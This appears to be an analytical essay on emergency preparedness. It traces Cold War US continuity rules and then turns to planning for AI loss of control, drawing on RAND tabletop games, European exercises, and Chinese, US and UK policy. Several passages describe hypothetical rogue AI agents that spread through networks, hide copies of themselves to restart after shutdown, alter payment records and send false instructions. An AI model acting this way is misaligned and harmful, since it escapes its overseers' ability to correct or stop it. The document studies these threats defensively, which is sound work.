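Having many emergency rules on paper can make a country look better prepared than it is. For example, FEMA's guidance suggested assuring the public that there was "no risk of insolvency of banking institutions by reason of war losses". The government could promise to cover every bank's losses in dollars, but it couldn't guarantee that the dollars would buy anything. Some people also feared that optimistic findings about recovery could make a nuclear war more likely by making it seem survivable.

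The other criticism concerned the power the plans gave the government. The orders prepared for the moment of attack included one to detain people "considered dangerous to national security" and another to censor communications crossing the border. Other parts of Plan D-Minus let the government requisition property and lodge refugees in homes against the owners' wishes. If no law gave the president a power he needed, and waiting for one would endanger the country, he was to rely on his "extraordinary powers" under the Constitution. Congress would meet as soon as possible, and officials had already drafted a resolution for it to pass approving his actions.

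According to Time, President Eisenhower had already initialled his standby orders, some of which would have imposed martial law. In 1970 the press revealed that the government had a censor on standby. Officials then dissolved the censorship unit and quietly gave its duties to another office. This is good evidence for the critics, because public objections changed which office held the power but did not remove it.

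*Doomsday Blueprints*, published by a libertarian institute in Mises Daily, argued that a president running the country from the top down would have added mass starvation to the devastation. That criticism fits the price freeze better than the banking regulation, which left decisions to local tellers because the planners did not think anyone at the top could make them.

The planners could reply that the alternative was to improvise. Anderson said in a statement issued with the regulation that the regulation would depend heavily on bank managers' judgement and depositors' cooperation, a more modest claim than FEMA's. Brown thought preparation was worth its small cost even if it might fail. That is a good argument for the banking rules, which mostly gave ordinary people permission to do their jobs, but a poor one for secret detention orders, because nobody outside the government could check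 who would be on the list.

### What remains of the system

The Code last changed in 1981. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the Federal Reserve's bunker lost its mission, and officials began closing other relocation centres or using them to store records. The retiring planners warned that "new dangers abound", such as the spread of nuclear weapons.

The duty to plan continued under *Executive Order 12656*, published in the Federal Register in 1988. In it, President Ronald Reagan told every federal department to prepare for any event that seriously threatens national security, including a "technological emergency", which could cover a loss of control of AI. Each department must arrange for succession, emergency delegation and the safekeeping of records, and be able to get its rules published in an emergency.

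But the order gives nobody the authority to carry out these plans. Officials need another law for that, and they are supposed to identify any powers they lack. This partly addresses the worry about concentrated power, but it also means a department could have an excellent continuity plan and still need Congress to authorize the most important part.

Later presidents have changed the details. In January 2025 the White House revoked most of a 2020 order on continuity and referred agencies to a new National Continuity Policy. Two months later, *Executive Order 14239* (2025) called for a resilience strategy within 90 days and a review of both that policy and Reagan's order.

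The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* was published in June 2026, about a year late. It calls for spreading command across regions and preserving payments and "trusted information flows", goals familiar from Cold War planning. It also calls for planning based on realistic risks rather than "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". That is sensible if it stops officials from preparing for everything. But nobody has yet seen a severe loss of control of AI, so an official could easily wrongly dismiss it as speculative.

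### If the attacker were an AI system

An AI catastrophe might be harder to recognize than a nuclear attack, which a US bank manager in 1961 would have known about within hours. If payments began to fail, the cause could be a software update, a criminal or an AI agent that had been inside the system for months. The banking regulation did not define "attack", so each bank would have had to guess whether the regulation applied. In its guidance, FEMA acknowledged that officials had issued no measures for a crisis without an attack.

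Parts of the Code gave regional officials extra powers once they lost contact with national authorities. Highway officials could spend money and hire people to clear roads, and the railway pension board's regional directors gained powers over staff. This trigger would suit AI better because a local official can tell that communications are down without knowing who or what caused it. These orders still assumed an attack or a national emergency, but a modern version could drop that condition.

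Another difference is that a bomb destroys bank records, while a hostile agent might alter them. A 1969 rule required Federal Reserve Banks to pay Treasury cheques without verifying the signatures. That was reasonable when a forger needed paper, ink and a way to reach the bank. An agent making false payments of $1,000 each, as fast as the agents acted in the Hugging Face attack, could take $17 million in a morning. Keeping banks open was the safest default in 1961, but it could be the most dangerous one if the payment system itself were compromised.

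The Treasury's regional payroll offices stored copies of their records on tape and punched cards at another site and updated them every month. Such copies would help if humans lost control of AI, because an AI agent could not alter a tape on a shelf, though the copy could be a month out of date. The agent could not rewrite rules in a paper binder either, but it might send a convincing false message that they had come into force.

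The planners also counted on undamaged areas to support the rest of the country. But an AI agent that exploited a flaw in widely used banking software could affect every town on the same day.

Automatic triggers become riskier when the warning can be false. Suppose software that monitors for an AI attack gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, or about 18 times in 50 years. If one real attack came in those years, 18 of the 19 alarms would be false, and each false alarm could freeze people's savings and start a run on the banks. Requiring a second, independent warning with the same error rate would reduce false alarms to about one every 2,700 years. But an agent that had broken into both systems could trigger or suppress both warnings.

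Letting a weak signal trigger only small powers would be safer. For example, a branch that had lost contact with its head office for six hours could pay each customer up to $200 in cash, using a printed list of balances. A false alarm would do little harm, and the power could lapse after three days unless the branch was still cut off. This would not help against an agent that kept the phones working and sent the branch believable instructions, because the staff would have no reason to use their emergency powers.

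## Government plans and crisis exercises for an AI emergency

No government has yet had to deal with AI agents outside human control while its country's phone, payment or power systems were also failing. Officials know about this combination only from written plans and tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis.

### Four rehearsals of a rogue AI crisis

RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page reports hundreds of such simulations. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, though experts disagree on the definition. The most relevant scenario is a "robot insurgency", which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Players took the roles of the US president's most senior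 security advisers in two-hour sessions that required no preparation.

In the first half of the exercise, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players have to advise the president on how to respond and prevent another attack. In the second half, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals. The players then have to decide what to do differently.

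Not knowing who the attacker was mattered so much because the best responses were incompatible. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks. A government would find it hard to ask for that help after spending a week mobilising against China.

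A week of uncertainty about whose AI is responsible is realistic. In July 2026, Hugging Face announced an intrusion, and five days passed before OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, while no government was deciding whether to go to war over it.

### What the players could not do

Every group wanted to switch off the infected machines but doubted that the United States could do so without switching off everything else. Players did not know which systems were most vulnerable. They had no list of what to unplug first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. Many of the robots might also have come from foreign manufacturers, whose help the government would need. Cutting a data centre's power would also be legally difficult.

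The players also wanted to study the agents and strike back at them. But most people who understand advanced AI work for private companies, and the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks to find out what the agents were doing. The players proposed counterattacks ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area, but they were unsure which would work.

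In one of the four sessions, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials could not trust ordinary calls and messages. This undermined almost all of their other proposals, which depended on coordinating with companies, allies and the public. The other groups' plans depended on the same coordination, but Smith and colleagues attribute this worry to only one group. The problem is easy to overlook when all the players are in the same room.

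Players in two groups discussed what the government should tell the public, but agreed only that it needed a message. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines as a kind of civil defence. Others replied that this could wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

In this scenario, assumption (1) fails first, because nobody can identify who is responsible. Assumptions (3) and (4) fail once the agents have spread too far for anyone to switch them off, and assumption (6) is failing by the second week. By then, a rule that required a report to Washington or an order from it would be of little use, but engineers at a power plant could still use a rule that let them disconnect the plant from the internet on their own judgement.

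### What role-play can show

Games like this are good at exposing decisions that nobody has prepared for. If experienced officials ask for a list of vulnerable systems and no one can produce it, someone should probably compile one. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, says their aim is preparedness, not prediction.

The results are much weaker evidence about what would happen in a real crisis. Players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue agent, but that was because the agents in the scenario had already spread through the world's networks. The researchers chose how capable the agents were, and nobody tested the players' countermeasures on real systems. Players also had no time to look anything up during the two-hour exercise, so a group might have asked for a plan that some agency already had.

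Of the 50 players across the four sessions, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the third session, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Points from a single session may reflect who took part, so gaps that all four groups noticed, such as the lack of a targeted shutdown, are more convincing.

RAND could learn more by giving some groups the tools that earlier groups asked for. Smith and colleagues suggest future sessions in which players can quickly trace the attack. If groups with these tools still chose badly, a lack of information would not be the only problem.

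Other scenarios in the series involve different causes of breakdown. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic and social disruption. In nearly all of them, players warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers very fast, and the report's main conclusion is that such disruption could outpace every tool the government has. AI companies are also making worst-case plans for this kind of trouble, as Curi (2026) reported in October in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*.

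### No agreed threshold for an emergency

Officials have to decide that there is an emergency before they can use an emergency plan. Somani and colleagues found in July 2025 that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Companies' safety frameworks also had different procedures for escalating a problem.

The first gap is in detection, because governments and developers do not agree on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs are. They rely mostly on tests before release and the developer's own monitoring, with little independent checking, but a model may behave differently once it is in use. Anyone can modify an open model without the developer's knowledge. Firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to contain a system, and stronger measures may fail if it has gained control of significant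 resources before anybody notices.

The missing threshold seems the most urgent of these problems because governments could fix it without any new technology. It also does the clearest harm. If the number of machines running the agents doubles every six hours, it will grow 16-fold while a cabinet spends a day debating whether it has an emergency.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards, whose weights anyone could download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer helped. Without agreed triggers, the officials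 debated what they were facing instead of responding to it.

The scenario involved misuse by criminals, so it provides little evidence about how to stop an agent that nobody controls. Two of the researchers had also worked on Somani and colleagues' report, and may have been looking for the same gap. But the players were real senior officials from three governments, and the crisis was milder than the one in the American game. If they struggled to classify organised crime, they would probably find a rogue agent harder to classify.

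The state had also publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer as a national champion, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure. A threshold agreed in advance would help with this kind of reluctance as well as with confusion. Chatham House, a British foreign affairs institute, recommends emergency powers that start automatically under pre-defined conditions, with limits set by the courts. For a national emergency, one such condition could be that agents are running in several organisations and their developer cannot switch them off. Officials could check this without agreeing on what "loss of control" means.

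### China's emergency plan

China has gone further than most countries in including AI in its general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) read this as a sign that the authorities take catastrophic AI risks seriously.

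The rest of the plan, printed in the Zhengzhou Daily (2025), gives reasons for some caution. It divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and threats to social order. The accidents include nuclear accidents, fires and failures of cybersecurity and data security, but not AI by name. An AI incident would presumably count as an accident, but if it closed hospitals or caused a bank run, it might also count as a public health incident or a threat to social order. The plan allows for this by requiring officials to deal with linked emergencies together, as Japan learned to do from Fukushima.

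The plan adds AI to a system with four phases, in which officials try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, watch for early signs, limit the harm once an emergency begins, and afterwards rebuild and learn from it. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. The guidelines define four levels of severity and recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Companies are to prepare for incidents and assess their own response afterwards.

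The guidelines do not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, though they set up basic channels that officials could later use for worse incidents. Under China's binding rules, providers of many public AI services must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. That assessment likewise emphasizes other matters, such as socialist values, discrimination and reliability, so a model could pass it and still be very hard to shut down.

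Zhang and colleagues conclude that emergency preparedness in China remains underdeveloped. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers commit in advance to specific safeguards for any model that reaches a dangerous level of ability. They also suggest that companies renting out computing power watch for signs that an AI system is copying itself. Voluntary promises are a weak substitute for legal requirements because companies can withdraw them, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

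Chinese regulators can move fast. After companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in early 2026, central authorities restricted its use in state-owned firms and government agencies. The national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data. However, this was at most deviation, and the regulators were giving orders to organisations that the state controls, which would have had no effect on agents running on stolen servers.

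### American and British plans

In the United States, the general duty to plan is broad enough to cover AI, but the resilience strategy of June 2026 discourages planning for extreme or speculative scenarios. China's plan calls on officials to think in terms of the worst and most extreme cases. That is a stock phrase in Chinese official documents, so it hardly proves that anybody has planned for a loss of control.

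Players in RAND's exercise believed the United States had not done the thinking needed for a detailed response plan. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that Homeland Security is responsible for making society resilient, but the public cannot tell whether its plans would still work in a nationwide loss of infrastructure. Secret plans may well exist, but they would not help a water company that has never seen them.

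Britain has focused on international principles. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. Business Quarter reported in December that he wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, so for now the proposal adds no domestic emergency powers.

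A promise to keep humans in control offers no guidance on what to do after they have lost it. But the compact could also set up a crisis channel between the United States and China, which are both in the G20. Players in all four of RAND's sessions wanted a channel to Beijing that already worked. The compact could name an office in each country that is staffed around the clock and set out how to confirm that a message is genuine. That would be far easier to negotiate than limits on AI development.

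Chatham House recommends drafting such agreements before a crisis so they are ready to adopt. In the European exercises, negotiations that began during the crisis were too slow. An American-led amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, was ready years before governments adopted it in 2016. Governments could likewise adopt a prepared draft on AI after an incident changed their minds.

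### Extremely costly or impossible

Gruetzemacher divides losses of control by whether people could regain control at extreme cost or not at all. This is close to the distinction between bounded and strict loss of control, but it leads to different kinds of spending. Governments need a response plan for incidents they could recover from. A response plan is useless if recovery is impossible, so governments have to make changes beforehand that would make recovery from the same incident possible, even if at extreme cost.

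Among recoverable cases, Gruetzemacher distinguishes an AI system that works against people from an accident in which AI systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise. An accident calls for circuit breakers, which cut connections automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. Against a hostile system, officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they were sure they could lift it safely.

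| Severity | Against an adversary | In an accident |
|---|---|---|
| No serious limits on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
| Serious limits | Shutting down networks, denying access to computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| Widespread shutdown | Cutting power and production | Coordinated shutdowns across borders |

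After containing an AI agent, officials would still have to find any hidden copies before reconnecting networks, and each extra day without networks would do more harm. The agent could have hidden copies of itself on thousands of home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the agent once governments ease their response.

Gruetzemacher suggests that governments should accept a drastic measure once an incident has done roughly as much damage as the measure itself would. If shutting down a region's networks would cost $50 billion, officials would act when the AI agents had caused about $50 billion of harm. The region would avoid a needless shutdown if the agents stopped earlier, and would otherwise lose about $100 billion in total, twice the cost of acting at once. But this limit on losses holds only if damage builds up gradually and a late shutdown works as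 well as an early one. When agents are copying themselves, a threshold based on how far they have spread would be safer.

For the impossible cases, the proposal is to rely on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can overcome. Robot hardware could be designed to stop working unless it regularly receives a cryptographic code from a system under human control. Power stations could have a physical off-switch that nobody can override over a network, and restarting them could require two people to be present. An AI system would then need to persuade people to help it, which is less certain to succeed than breaking into a computer.

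Gruetzemacher wants experts to compile an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep recovery possible. Nuclear regulators also had lists, but the events missing from them accounted for most of the risk of core damage. Safeguards based on an incomplete list might still be worth having, but many would achieve little unless most countries adopted them.

### Manual valves and spare radios

Some preparations help whatever the cause of an emergency. RAND's players called these "no-regret" measures and included stronger defences for critical infrastructure and military communications. For example, officials might think an attack has a 40% chance of coming from a foreign state, a 30% chance of coming from a rogue agent and a 30% chance of coming from criminals. A response designed for the most likely culprit would then have a 60% chance of being wrong, but a hospital with its own water and a working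 radio would be better off in all three cases.

When attackers hit the controllers of American water utilities, crews were able to respond even though officials had not worked out how the attackers got in. In Minnesota, the city of Plymouth lost its mobile connection to two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, so staff ran them by hand, according to ComplexDiscovery. South St. Paul also switched to manual operation, and Braham isolated its system and restored it from a backup. But these are small systems, and some utilities elsewhere had to tell customers to boil their water. Running a national power grid by hand would be much harder, especially if automation had replaced the people who knew how.

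There is also an economic case for planning, which may persuade finance ministers who consider rogue AI far-fetched. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. If AI accidents become normal, a country's gain from AI is what remains after subtracting the losses they cause. A country that earned $100 billion a year from AI and lost $60 billion to accidents would do worse than one that earned $80 billion and lost $20 billion.

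Gruetzemacher adds that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know that people will still have food, medicine and some power. That is probably true, though that knowledge could also make them more likely to order one by mistake. The claim that resilience would deter an AI system from trying to take over is more speculative, since the system might wait for a better moment.

Much of this work falls to people outside government. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) suggest in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* that even small businesses keep an inventory of where they use AI and a procedure for humans to override it. If enough companies did so, officials in a crisis could start with something closer to the list that RAND's players lacked.

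### Does preparing for the worst distract from preventing it?

Zhang and colleagues compare AI risk to fire and say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. Such a preference reflects the worry that money and experts are limited and that there is no escape from a strict loss of control.

Whether to fund response or prevention depends on how seriously one takes the risk of a strict loss of control. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that there is a 2% chance of a bounded loss of control costing $1 trillion and a 0.1% chance of a strict one costing $100 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion from the first and $100 billion from the second. A response programme that halved the damage in the bounded case would save an expected $10 billion. A prevention programme that made both events a tenth less likely would save an expected $12 billion, but only $2 billion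 of that would come from the bounded case. Response is therefore the better use of the money if strict loss of control is ruled out, but prevention may be better if it is not.

Preparation can also weaken prevention by making people overconfident. A government that believes it can contain an escaped model may let companies take more risks with the next one. In every session, at least some players wanted plans to keep AI development going during the attack because they expected to need AI to defend against AI, but continuing development could add to the danger.

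Most resilience work competes little with efforts to prevent an AI emergency. A utility that teaches its staff to open valves by hand takes no one away from AI safety research, and better monitoring of AI systems helps with both prevention and response. Researchers have also put far more effort into prevention so far, so the first few response plans may be unusually useful for the effort they take. But prevention and response do compete for the small group of people who can analyse an advanced model. Chatham House wants government AI safety institutes to take on formal duties in a crisis alongside their research, and an institute that kept its best evaluators on call would test fewer models before release unless it could hire more.
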